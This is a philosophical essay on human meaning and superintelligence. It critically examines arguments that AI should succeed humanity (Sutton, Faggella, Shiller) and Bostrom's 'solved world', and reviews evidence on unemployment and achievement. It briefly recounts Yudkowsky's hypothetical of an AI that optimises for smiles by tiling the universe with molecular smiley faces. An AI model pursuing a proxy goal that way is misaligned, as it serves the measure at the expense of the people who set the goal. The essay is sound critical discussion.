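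In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 that it increasingly appeared they were. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Arena's essay treats this idea as good news. It argues that people want a meaning of life to be cosmic in scale, relevant to their own lives and morally good, and that creating superintelligence could be all three. It would be relevant to people's own lives because companies train AI on human writing, so a successor would have learned from our novels and our most careless posts.

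Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity instead of resisting it. His case is mostly a prediction. He says that no single authority could stop the research, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He adds that people can choose to see these beings as offspring to be proud of or as a horror.

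Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, is more selective. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main criteria are consciousness and autopoiesis, or self-creation, by which he means that the intelligence should keep expanding its powers and exploring new possibilities. He wants governments to slow the race to build AI until people know how to make a worthy successor.

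### A direction in evolution is not yet a purpose

Arena compares humanity with a finch's curved beak, whose purpose is to crack hard nuts although nobody designed it. But finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive. No earlier species survived by building superintelligent machines, so building them can't explain human existence in the same way.

It is also hard to say that evolution has been heading towards intelligence. Some lineages developed large brains, but tapeworms lost their guts, cave fish lost their eyes, and bacteria still thrive without brains. Even if there were such a trend, nobody would have a duty to advance it, just as nobody has a duty to waste energy because the universe is slowly running down.

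Arena also discusses a case from Nozick, in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. This would explain why humans exist and what they are good for, but nobody would take it as a reason to let themselves be eaten. Arena answers that a purpose must also be good, and that creating superintelligence is a better purpose than being food. That is a fair reply, but it means that the reason to create superintelligence is that the result would be good, and evolution gives no further reason to do it.

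Even if succession is inevitable, as Sutton claims, that doesn't make it humanity's purpose either. He could reply that people can still influence how it happens, and should prepare for it as they prepare for old age. This is sensible advice if he is right, but people can prepare for something without thinking it is their purpose, as they usually do when they save for old age.

Another difficulty is explaining why the successors matter. If humans matter because they create greater minds, and those minds matter because they create still greater ones, the source of value is always one generation away. Some generation's lives have to be worth living for their own sake. A defender can say that the machines' lives will be, but then needs to explain why human lives are not.

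### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In his early writing, Yudkowsky also argued that people should build a superintelligence whether or not anything is really good. The argument resembled a bet. He reasoned that if some things really are good, a superintelligence will discover what they are, and if nothing is, nobody loses anything, even if the machine kills everyone.

The bet leaves out the possibility, which Kahane raised against Williams, that things can matter even if their value comes from human concerns. In that case a machine could destroy a great deal of value without being wrong about the fabric of the universe. The argument also works only if a machine that discovered what was good would care about it.

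Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 and within months began to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he later wrote that his more embarrassing error had been to treat morality as mysterious. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced the end of his folly to the moment he understood the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers events towards some kind of result. Natural selection is one example, and it produced the eye and the malaria parasite without having any values.

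His contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes how a machine could go wrong. Engineers show an AI pictures of smiling people, labelled as highly valuable. At first it makes people smile, and everything looks fine. When it becomes intelligent enough, it fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Its reasoning is sound, because this is an extremely effective way of producing what it values.

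Defenders of the successor view can reply that many moral mistakes come from ignorance or muddled thinking, and that more intelligent beings would make fewer of them. Thorstad mentions the related suggestion that greater general intelligence might improve moral reasoning, given suitable moral motivation. But the motivation is the difficult part. Someone who is cruel to fish because he thinks they can't feel pain might stop if he learned that they can. A torturer already knows that his victim is in pain, and learning more about pain would only make him better at causing it.

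Faggella doesn't assume that every superintelligence would deserve to succeed us, but a conscious torturer whose powers kept growing would seem to meet both of his criteria. He could add kindness as a third, or he could trust, as Yudkowsky originally did, that a mind exploring far beyond ours would leave cruelty behind.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful philosophical defence of replacement doesn't depend on evolution or on the wisdom of machines. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued roughly as follows:

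1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
2. They will be able to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so these creatures could have much better lives than we do, using fewer resources.
3. Resources are limited, so what goes to humans is not available for better lives.
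4. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to do it, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, through smaller generations or by having artificial children.
6. So we should bring about human extinction and use the resources for artificial creatures.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity, and he would not stop anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, but calls it "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

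Shiller defends the fourth premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, by comparing it with the widely held view that we shouldn't enrich ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain. Suppose a country keeps burning coal, and people two centuries later suffer for it. A different energy policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those particular people would never have existed. The policy has therefore not made any of them worse off. If it is still wrong, he argues, it must be because it leads to lower well-being, and then we should also have a reason to choose higher well-being.

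An opponent can give a different explanation of why it is wrong to leave people living with coal smoke. Perhaps everyone who comes to exist has a claim to a habitable planet, and the people living with the smoke can complain that nobody respected it. A healthy, contented girl born in 2200 has no such complaint, even if a happier machine could have existed in her place. On this view, people must leave good enough conditions for whoever comes to exist, but they don't have to create the beings who would enjoy those conditions most.

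Shiller also considers three objections to his conclusion. The first is that human imperfections make life better, since overcoming difficulties can be valuable. He replies that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles were good for them. The second is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller thinks that building new minds will probably be easier than repairing ours, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than people, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

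The last concession weakens the case for extinction considerably. Suppose machines get ten times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If humans keep 0.01% of everything, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, total well-being is 9.9991 instead of the 10 it would be if machines had everything, a loss of less than 0.01%. Even a slight reason to want humans around would outweigh that loss. Shiller's premises may support giving most resources to machines, but they hardly support human extinction.

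### Whether the successors would be conscious

Shiller admits that his assumption about artificial consciousness is controversial. He suggests that if artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, engineers could build creatures that act just as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think that they have experiences too. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that people would have to recognise the rights of machines that claimed them "with originality, humor, and wit", and that he would salute such machines if they made humans obsolete. But language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including jokes, so their wit is weaker evidence of experience than it would be in a machine that hadn't learned from such writing.

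If we are alone in the universe and our successors feel nothing, replacing humanity might leave only something like Kahane's unseen canyons, impressive structures that are good for nobody. Someone who simply maximised expected value might still take the risk. If a world of conscious machines would be worth ten times as much as a human one, and a world of unconscious machines would be worth nothing, replacement has the higher expected value whenever the chance that the machines are conscious is above 10%. At 11%, maximising expected value would mean accepting an 89% chance of losing everything that matters.

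Most people would find it reckless to replace humanity with machines that might not be conscious, and a defender of replacement doesn't have to accept that risk. Humans could wait until they understood consciousness better, or keep some people alive in case they were wrong. Waiting would delay the benefits, but extinction could not be undone if the machines turned out not to be conscious.

### Consent, and replacing those who have value

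Shiller's peaceful extinction would need almost everyone's cooperation for a very long time. If 99% of people decided not to have children, about 80 million would still want families. If they and their descendants had four surviving children per couple and a generation took 25 years, the population would return to eight billion in about 170 years. To prevent this, someone would have to persuade or force them not to have children, and Shiller rejects force. His thesis therefore does not justify imposing extinction on people who have not chosen it.

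Replacing people without their consent would wrong them, even if the gain were large. Anyone who says that a large enough gain makes consent irrelevant is treating people as containers for value, to be discarded when a bigger one is ready. A man who killed his neighbours and raised a happier family in their house would still have wronged them, and the new family's happiness couldn't make up for it because the wrong doesn't come from a shortage of happiness.

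If everyone does agree and lives out a full life, nobody suffers this wrong, but something valuable still ends. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when somewhat better replacements are available. Few parents would exchange their son for a slightly more talented boy. Cohen did not claim that this reason always outweighs others, so Shiller could accept it and reply that the gain from replacement would be enormous. It is hard to say how strong the reason is for preserving a species, as opposed to a son.

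The last generations might also suffer more than Shiller expects. Many things people care about, such as medical research or a language, seem to depend on others carrying them on. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher answers that artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful by providing a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after our own. His answer works best if the successors resemble us, because the more they surpass us, the less likely they are to care about medicine for human bodies or poems in Welsh.

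### Partiality and prejudice

Shiller thinks people resist replacement because they are attached to their own kind, and he compares this attachment to bias towards one's own race or sex. Williams defended taking the human side, but one can also answer Shiller without defending a general preference for humans. Racists harm existing people or ignore their interests, whereas preferring humans cannot harm artificial creatures that nobody has built yet.

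A defender can reply with the example of a man who hopes that no more black children will be born. He is a racist even if he never harms anyone, so a preference can be prejudiced even when it concerns only people who don't exist yet. But he wants to keep a group of people out of the future, while someone who wants humanity to continue can welcome artificial creatures as well.

The language of the successor view also relies on partiality. Moravec wrote of children, Sutton speaks of offspring and Shiller of "artificial progeny". Suppose that aliens who live better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently arrive and ask us to die out and leave them the Earth. The fourth premise implies that we should agree if our loss would be comparatively small. Many people who could imagine making way for their mind children would refuse the aliens. They would be treating the two differently because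 of kinship, and if kinship can justify favouring machines, it can also justify favouring human grandchildren.

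## Purpose: having something to live for when nothing needs doing

After a machine has finished her vaccine, the malaria researcher can still go for a run, teach her son to read and cook for her friends. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would become of activities like these if machines could take them over too. He supposes that people build superintelligence safely, use it well and arrive in a "solved world". They are then in a **post-instrumental condition**, in which no practical end requires human effort. The worry about purpose runs:

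1. Human effort has a point only because it brings about some end.
2. In a post-instrumental condition, machines can bring about every end better than human effort can.
3. Effort has no point when something better is available to bring about the same end.
4. So human effort will have no point.

The third premise is the weaker form of the claim that being surpassed makes an activity pointless. In a solved world it would apply even to making dinner, because a better cook would always be available and cost nothing. Bostrom resists the conclusion in two ways. He denies that effort has a point only because of its results, and he looks for ends that a machine cannot bring about on a person's behalf.

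Part of the dispute is about what "purpose" means. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom described a purpose as something worthwhile that you have to work at for some time, using your different abilities. If a purpose must be something you *have to* work at, then by definition nobody has one once nothing requires effort. But if a purpose is just a reason that organises a person's effort, a woman who spends ten years learning the cello for love of it has one, even if a pill could teach her overnight.

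The worry is also psychological. Bostrom compares the needs of ordinary life, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He asks whether people would turn into contented "pleasure blobs" without those needs.

### From the end of work to the end of need

Suppose a postman keeps fit by walking his round. In a post-work society, machines do all the jobs, so he takes up running instead. In a post-scarcity society, he also has everything money can buy, including a trainer and a track, but he still has to do the running himself. Daniel Smith, in a blog post for the Times of Israel, makes a similar point about Bill Gates, who still has to go to the gym despite his wealth. In the post-instrumental condition, tiny robots keep the postman fit while he sleeps, so he no longer needs to run for the sake of his heart.

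Studying would also become unnecessary once a machine could write a new language directly into someone's brain. Bostrom expects this to take longer, and until then people who want to understand a book will still have to read it. He told Johnathan Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that the machine would have to interpret and rewrite perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells without damaging what was already there.

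Matthew Hammerton (2024), in his review of *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of practical reasons for effort in general "deep redundancy". Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by developing a leisure culture, which would educate them for hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts. The postman who took up running coped this way until deep redundancy removed his reason to run.

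Growing wealth has not freed people from work so far. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom roughly estimates that they work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the gain, partly on things that are valuable only if other people have less. Two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht, however much the economy grows. But wanting more gives people a reason to work only if working would get them more, and it wouldn't once machines did every job better and more cheaply.

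### Bostrom's defences

The Independent describes Bostrom's answer as "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, which machines could supply directly. Bostrom finds pleasure intellectually dull but thinks it might be the most important single thing in a solved world. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, treats it as a guarantee against the worst, since anyone who could find nothing else to do could live in bliss. Machines could also supply the *feeling* of profound meaning, as some drugs do now. This would remove boredom and misery, but it would not answer the argument that effort would actually be pointless, because someone who felt indispensable while machines did everything would be mistaken.

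Bostrom next adds what he calls experience texture, so that people take pleasure *in* something, such as a beautiful object or a truth they have understood. Their minds could also be improved, perhaps enough to appreciate art as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog, in Alexander's comparison. Someone who lived a very long time might run out of great art, but Bostrom notes that they could keep enjoying tea, because a cup on their 200th birthday may be as good as one on their 100th. People would then be in touch with things of value outside themselves, but they would still have nothing to do except pay attention.

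Activities that people do for their own sake give them something to do, so they are counterexamples to the first premise. The postman who finds that he likes running can carry on. But it is hard to know in advance how many activities would keep their appeal. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* reports Bostrom's finding that much of what people value for its own sake is also largely instrumental, and loses its appeal when they are no longer helping. A woman may believe she loves gardening, then discover when perfect vegetables appear without her that she had loved feeding her family.

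Bostrom's fourth defence is artificial purpose. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole using a golf club, so carrying it there by hand would not achieve it. People in a solved world could likewise set themselves goals that ruled out asking a machine. Such goals bring back effort, skill and the possibility of failure, and they can organise years of someone's life. But nobody needs the result. A golfer can give up at the ninth hole without making anyone worse off, and he can change his goal whenever it becomes inconvenient.

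Alexander doubts that sport would stay interesting anyway. If scientists could calculate exactly how much each person would lift after each year of perfect training, the result of a weightlifting contest might depend on who had missed a session for their mother's funeral. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without the helpful machines, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would die. The danger would be real, but someone would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changed her mind on the way down.

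The last defence relies on other people. Suppose Ben cares about Anna, and Anna wants Ben himself to climb a mountain. Ben then has a real purpose, because he can't satisfy her wish by sending a machine. Anna could even adopt the wish as a gift, to give him something to do. Alexander finds this defence a little gimmicky, and he is right about the gift version. If Anna wants the climb only so that Ben will have a purpose, Ben can reasonably ask her to want something else. In a world where people can edit their own desires, she could also take a pill to remove the wish.

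A purpose that comes from another person's wish is not a gimmick if that person already had the wish. A girl who wants her father at her school concert simply wants him there, and isn't trying to give him a purpose. She could take the pill too, but most fathers would find that a sad solution.

### Tasks that nobody can delegate

The father at the concert shows what is wrong with the second premise. Some ends require a particular person to bring them about, so a machine can't achieve them at all, let alone better.

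Some promises can be kept only by the person who made them. A man who promises his brother that the roof will be mended by winter can keep his word by having a machine mend it. But if he promises to visit every Sunday, he can't send a robot instead, even one that looks exactly like him and is better company, because he promised to come himself. Similarly, nobody can apologise, forgive or mourn on someone else's behalf. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if a friend had left it to an AI, however good the jokes were. Alexander mentions fasting on Yom Kippur and honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

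These tasks are less arbitrary than golf, where the player made his own rules and can drop them. A man who promised to visit his brother is bound by the promise unless his brother releases him.

But his brother may come to prefer the robot's company and say so, and then there is nothing left to keep. Greenberg told Bostrom about a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but no longer felt that way about all her friends. Bostrom also expects demand for some human workers, such as priests, prostitutes and politicians, to last because customers want a human. That demand could also fade if customers changed their minds. This defence therefore depends on people's attachment to one another, which good enough artificial companions might weaken.

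Raising a child is a harder case because the child's interests are at stake. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could build a perfect substitute for a parent, so that you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting", as The Independent quotes him. He told Bi that replacing a parent would still destroy a valuable, continuing relationship between two particular people, even if nobody noticed.

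Both claims can be true of different parts of what a parent does. A machine might be better at teaching fractions, and a father who insisted on teaching them badly so that he could feel useful would be putting his own needs ahead of his daughter's. He can let the machine teach her and still be the person who has known her since she was born.

Bostrom thinks there may be many more reasons of this type than people now notice. He compares them to stars, which are hidden during the day by the brightness of the sun. The sun stands for problems such as pain, injustice and unpaid bills. Without those problems, people could give more weight to "quiet values" such as upholding a tradition or giving their lives a beautiful shape. This is a hopeful guess, but it fits how people often behave at funerals, where they care a great deal about details such as who reads the poem.

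Undelegable tasks would give some people less purpose than others. The malaria researcher could not replace her old purpose with a visit to her brother, because she wanted to change the lives of millions of strangers. A man with no family, friends or religion would have few undelegable tasks. Alexander points out that most people already don't transform society and are just getting by, but that will not console those who do more.

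### Objections from Hammerton, Hanson and others

Bostrom suggests that the riches of a solved world might make up for a loss of meaning. One of Hammerton's two philosophical complaints is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure or beauty against meaning, so nobody can tell whether the compensation is enough. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that life in a solved world would be better overall than a good life now, but it matters less for people whose present lives are bad. Bostrom thinks that getting rid of existing evils might be reason enough to want a solved world, and the parents of a child with leukaemia could agree without knowing how to weigh health against meaning.

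Hammerton also points out that Bostrom offers a theory of meaning without defending it against its rivals. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant would fail this test. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. He could also answer that people with tasks they can't delegate are not entirely redundant. A father who turns up at the concert produces something good that would not otherwise exist, so he passes Metz's test, though in a smaller way than someone who cures a disease.

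Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a blog review, questions how much people need purpose. It criticizes Bostrom for only briefly mentioning Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, which it considers a stronger argument than his main ones. If those cultures are right, a solved world would remove an attachment that people are better off without. But a monk may need years of practice to let go of ambition, and that practice gives him something to do each day that no machine can do for him.

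The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, finds Bostrom's question hard to care about. He thinks people are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control of far more capable beings for long, and he is more interested in what those beings would do. He also doubts anyone in such a future would share Bostrom's values, which he considers typical of academics in rich Western societies. People in other times and places have cared more about honour, conquest and having countless descendants.

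Hanson may well be right that a long and comfortable retirement for humanity is improbable, but Bostrom asks what would follow if it happened. His question also arises already, on a small scale, whenever someone prefers an AI's advice to a friend's. And the people who had to live in that world would care about different things than a forecaster does. On changing values, the example of honour supports Bostrom's case more than it weakens it. A warrior can't win honour by having a machine be brave for him, so a society that valued honour would have plenty of tasks that people couldn't delegate. Conquest would be different, since a machine could do it for them.

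Bostrom told a New York Times podcast that young children and healthy retired people often live well without working. The AI Philosopher, a newsletter, accuses him of recommending a life of freeloading, arguing that children can play because adults work for them and that retired people have already done their share. Its author remembers scrounging lunches from his friends at school. He later joined a college fraternity where new members had to wash the dishes and mop the floors, and he learned there that anyone who didn't do his share was letting the others down.

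Freeloading is wrong in the fraternity example because when one student skips the dishes, another has to wash them. If a machine washes them, nobody has to do the first student's share. The charge of freeloading likewise doesn't fit a solved world whose machines feel nothing, because people who live off those machines burden no one. The charge becomes much more serious if the machines can suffer or have projects of their own. People would then be exploiting them, and would again have a good reason to do their own chores.

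The author also claims that only the things you earn have value in life. This can't be right, because a baby has not earned her mother's love and it is one of the best things she will ever have. A more plausible version is that giving to others is good for the giver. A solved world would leave people less to give, since nobody would need their money or labour, but they could still give their company to anyone who wanted it.

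### Danaher's virtual utopia

John Danaher had approached the problem through work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that most paid work is bad for the people who do it and that they should welcome its disappearance. He worries more about automation outside work. If machines make the discoveries and solve the social problems, what people do could lose its connection to what happens in the world, leaving them as spectators.

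Danaher compares two responses. In what he calls the Cyborg Utopia, people merge with technology so that they can keep competing with machines. In the Virtual Utopia, they give up trying to be practically important and devote themselves to games and other pursuits in which little is at stake outside the activity. He prefers the Virtual Utopia, partly because becoming cyborgs might preserve the competition that makes work so unpleasant now. A chess club would count as "virtual" in his sense, even though it isn't a computer simulation. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who thought that people in a perfect world would spend their time playing games.

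The Cyborg Utopia is an attempt to make Bostrom's second premise false by improving people until machines no longer outdo them. It might work for a while, but a system without a human part could probably improve faster. The Virtual Utopia leaves the premise in place and relies mainly on what Bostrom calls artificial purpose. It would also contain more than games. Members of a chess club, for example, would become friends and make promises to one another that were as real as any made today.

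### Lives without work

Whether people could cope without things they have to do is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from Marienthal, a small industrial town south of Vienna. Its only factory shut in 1930, leaving 1,200 workers unemployed and almost three-quarters of the population dependent on the state, according to Marcus. The Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the town to find out whether long-term unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary.

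*Marienthal* (1933), by a team that included Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, reported that the unemployed were apathetic and had stopped using even the few opportunities they had left. The team spent six months collecting evidence, including records on 478 families, detailed life histories of 62 people, time sheets for 80 and meal records for 40 families (Migrant Knowledge, 2020). Oeser's 1939 summary of the study reports that the team classed 23% of families as unbroken, 69% as resigned and 8% as broken. People read very little, although they had all day to read. They were late even for meals, and 88 out of 100 men carried no watch.

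This looks like Bostrom's insect without its exoskeleton, and it is a warning to anyone who expects a leisure culture to grow by itself. But the people of Marienthal were also very poor, and Oeser notes that their health suffered badly. Hunger may make people lose interest in books whether or not they have jobs. The study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of poverty, because it had no comparison town where people had lost their work but kept their income.

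Later research covers far more people. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined 237 studies that compared employed and unemployed people at one time and 87 that followed people over time. Among the unemployed, 34% had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. The unemployed were more distressed by an average of 0.51 standard deviations. If distress follows a bell curve, the average unemployed person was more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs. The studies that followed people over time indicated that distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs, but also that unemployment causes distress. The harm was greater in countries with weak protection for the unemployed or very unequal incomes, so some of it probably comes from poverty and insecurity, which a solved world would remove.

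A newer review suggests a smaller effect. In *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies, all of which followed people forward in time. Unemployed people had more symptoms than employed people by 0.19 standard deviations, which would put the average unemployed person above about 58% of the employed. Symptoms fell when people found work again. Sterud and colleagues rate the certainty of all these results as low.

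These studies can't tell us whether people suffer because they have nothing useful to do or because others expect them to have a job. The economists Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found a clever way to separate the two. When a long-term unemployed person retires, daily life hardly changes, but nobody expects a retired person to work. Their 2011 working paper used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009 and asked how satisfied they were with life on a scale from 0 to 10. The averages were:

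| Situation before retiring | Last interview before retirement | First interview after |
|---|---|---|
| Employed (2,115 people) | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Long-term unemployed (696 people) | 6.12 | 6.47 |

The unemployed gained about a third of a point when they retired, although retiring made them no more useful. According to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), a rise of this size is about twice what newlyweds experience. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that unemployment hurts partly because it breaks a social norm, which no longer applies after retirement. After adjusting for health, income, job search and other differences, they found that men with no earlier long spell of unemployment gained 0.41 points compared with similar people who retired from a job. For such women the gain was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. In a summary, the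 economists take the larger effect on men as support for their explanation, presumably because the expectation to have a job is stronger for men.

Retirement may also bring relief because a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit, and adjusting for income would not fully capture that security. Retirement closed only about a third of the gap between the two groups, though the remaining difference partly reflects factors such as health and income. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people can't be content unless others need their work. The working paper also cites British research in which the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller in regions with higher unemployment. If nobody had a job, the shame of not having one might disappear, although no region in these studies was close to that level of unemployment.

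The people in these studies lived in societies that depended on human work. The parents of Marienthal still had children who depended on them. The German retirees could look after their grandchildren, and nearly 6% of those who had been unemployed lived with someone who needed care. Many could also look back on decades of work, which a child born after an intelligence explosion could never do. In a post-instrumental condition, nobody would be poor or ashamed of being unemployed, which should make life easier than it was in Marienthal. But machines could also look after the grandchildren, which might make life harder than it was for the German retirees. Because some of these differences would make people more satisfied and others less, we can't use the studies to estimate even roughly how satisfied people would be.

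Guaranteed jobs would be more useful before machines can do everything. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends using the gains from AI to guarantee people socially valuable jobs, because a basic income would give them security but might leave a "meaning vacuum". Employed Germans who retired on pensions were, on average, as satisfied as before, so income without work doesn't always create such a vacuum. The case for guaranteed jobs is stronger for younger people, because others still expect them to work. It would weaken as machines improved, because more workers would know that their jobs existed only to keep them busy. A job sitting with hospital patients could still be worth doing if the patients wanted a person there.

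## Achievement: the worth of doing what machines do better

People who have plenty to do may still want to achieve something. A man could fill his weeks with visits to his brother and his daughter's concerts, and still wish he had once done something really difficult. Here is an argument that an intelligence explosion would put achievement out of his reach:

1. An achievement is valuable only if it produces something worth having that would otherwise be missing.
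2. After an intelligence explosion, machines would supply everything worth having, whatever people did.
3. So no human achievement would be valuable.

The argument makes the value of an achievement depend on being needed. But people also admire achievements for their results, their difficulty, the skill they take and being the first of their kind. To see which of these reasons could be lost to machines, suppose a mathematician called Ruth spends three years proving a theorem about prime numbers.

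### Difficulty and competence

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), summarising her book *Achievement* in *Featured Philosop-her*, says an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in some product. Tying your shoelaces is not normally an achievement, but it is for Jim, who has only one arm. Reaching the top of Everest is an achievement for a climber but not for someone who arrives by helicopter. The competence requirement excludes people who work hard without understanding what they are doing, but it allows for luck, which played a part in the development of penicillin.

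An achievement can be valuable even if its product is not. Paula Radcliffe's record marathon was an achievement, though crossing a finish line has no value in itself. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that even when the product is as valuable as a cure for cancer, it doesn't account for all the value of the achievement. Difficult activities exercise the will, and competent ones exercise reason. Following a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, she holds that using such characteristically human capacities is good in itself.

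If Bradford is right, an achievement doesn't need to supply something that would otherwise be missing to be valuable. Ruth's three years of work were difficult, and she knew what she was doing. A machine that could prove the theorem in a second does not change this, just as a helicopter parked at base camp does not make the mountain less steep. Ruth's will and reason also don't have to be the best there are for her achievement to have value.

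Effort may not be what we admire, though. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a violinist who plays a nearly impossible piece perfectly and with little effort. Bradford can't reply that the piece's complexity makes it difficult, since she points out that speaking one's native language is extremely complex but easy. She could count the violinist's years of practice as effort, but some people need much less practice than others, and we don't think less of their playing. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that her account relies too narrowly on the will, and that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. On that view, a flash of insight could count in Ruth's favour even if it took no effort.

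Bradford also has to explain why people shouldn't wash all their clothes by hand on a washboard. She accepts that washing them this way would be an achievement but replies that people usually have more valuable ones to pursue. She adds that many people bake bread or brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. This is a good reply, but it leaves open what makes one difficult activity more valuable than another.

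The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests an answer in *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas). He thinks the best achievements combine many smaller goals as means to a larger one. In his simple scoring system, each achieved goal is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal that was a means to it. Suppose Ruth's theorem rests on two lemmas, or intermediate results, and each lemma rests on two smaller results. The theorem scores 7, the lemmas score 3 each and the four smaller results score 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated results would score only 7. Hurka suggests we might also give little value to goals that repeat the same task, which would explain what is wrong with the washboard. His scores don't depend on who else could have reached the same goals.

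### Being first and being needed

Ruth might protest that she wasn't trying to exercise her will. She wanted to find out something that nobody knew. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 essay, takes this wish seriously, because he grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life. He considers an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Making a discovery is valuable in its own right.
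2. Nobody can be the first to discover something that is already known.
3. Machines will make all the discoveries that remain.
4. So people will lose something valuable that they can never get back.

He compares this to the end of polar exploration. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to arrive "without the reward of priority".

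Lederman has come to think that discovery is not valuable in its own right. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think that Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still prevented a great deal of suffering on Earth. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

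The example is less decisive than it looks, because the alien's discovery never reached us. It suggests that being first in the universe doesn't matter, but being first in one's own community still might. If a colleague in London had published the same finding a year earlier, Fleming would have had a much smaller part in the history of medicine. Machines would be like the colleague, since we would hear about their discoveries. But Fleming's main loss would have been that people no longer needed his discovery. Much of the value of being first may therefore come from being needed.

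Lederman agrees that being needed is valuable. He thinks that meeting other people's significant needs makes the worker's own life go well, and that everyone should admit that the end of such work would be a loss. But he denies that the loss would outweigh the gains. Much of the work people do now is bad for them. Luo Huazhong quit his factory job in Sichuan and couldn't find one that left him time for himself. In 2021 he wrote a viral post in praise of "lying flat". Love, friendship and art would survive the end of necessary work, and Lederman thinks they are more important. He considers it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because you lose the chance to be a hero.

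That charge is fair against a doctor who wants disease to continue, but not against one who is glad it has gone and misses her work. Lederman also allows for her kind of regret. In Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's parents grew up, local dialects have different words for boiled and dried chestnuts. Young people no longer speak them, and he thinks it is reasonable to grieve the loss of the dialects. But he doesn't hear even the old people wish to go back fifty years, when they were less sure of a meal.

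### One theorem in three situations

The effect of machines on Ruth's achievement depends on what they have done and what they could do:

| What might make her proof valuable | No machine can prove the theorem | A machine has already proved it | A machine could prove it, but nobody has asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | A new theorem | Nothing new, unless her method is | A new theorem |
| Difficulty | Three years' work | Nearly the same, if she doesn't look | Three years' work |
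| Skill | All hers | All hers, if she doesn't look | All hers |
| Being first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Being needed | Yes, unless a colleague was close | No | Only if nobody would have asked |

Knowing that a machine has proved the theorem would make Ruth's task slightly easier even if she never looked at its proof. She would no longer risk spending three years trying to prove something false.

If nobody has asked the machine, whether Ruth was needed depends on what would have happened without her. If a passer-by pulls a drowning man out of the sea while the lifeguard is asleep, she has saved his life. If the lifeguard was about to dive in, the passer-by was just as brave, but the man would have lived anyway. If nobody would ever have put the question to the machine, people have Ruth to thank for the theorem. Even machines that could supply everything worth having might not do so, because there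 may be interesting questions that nobody thinks to ask.

But Ruth could have asked the machine herself. If engineers needed the theorem to make an aircraft safe, it would be wrong for her to spend three years on it for the challenge. In a world with such machines, people could keep for themselves mainly the problems that nobody urgently needed solved.

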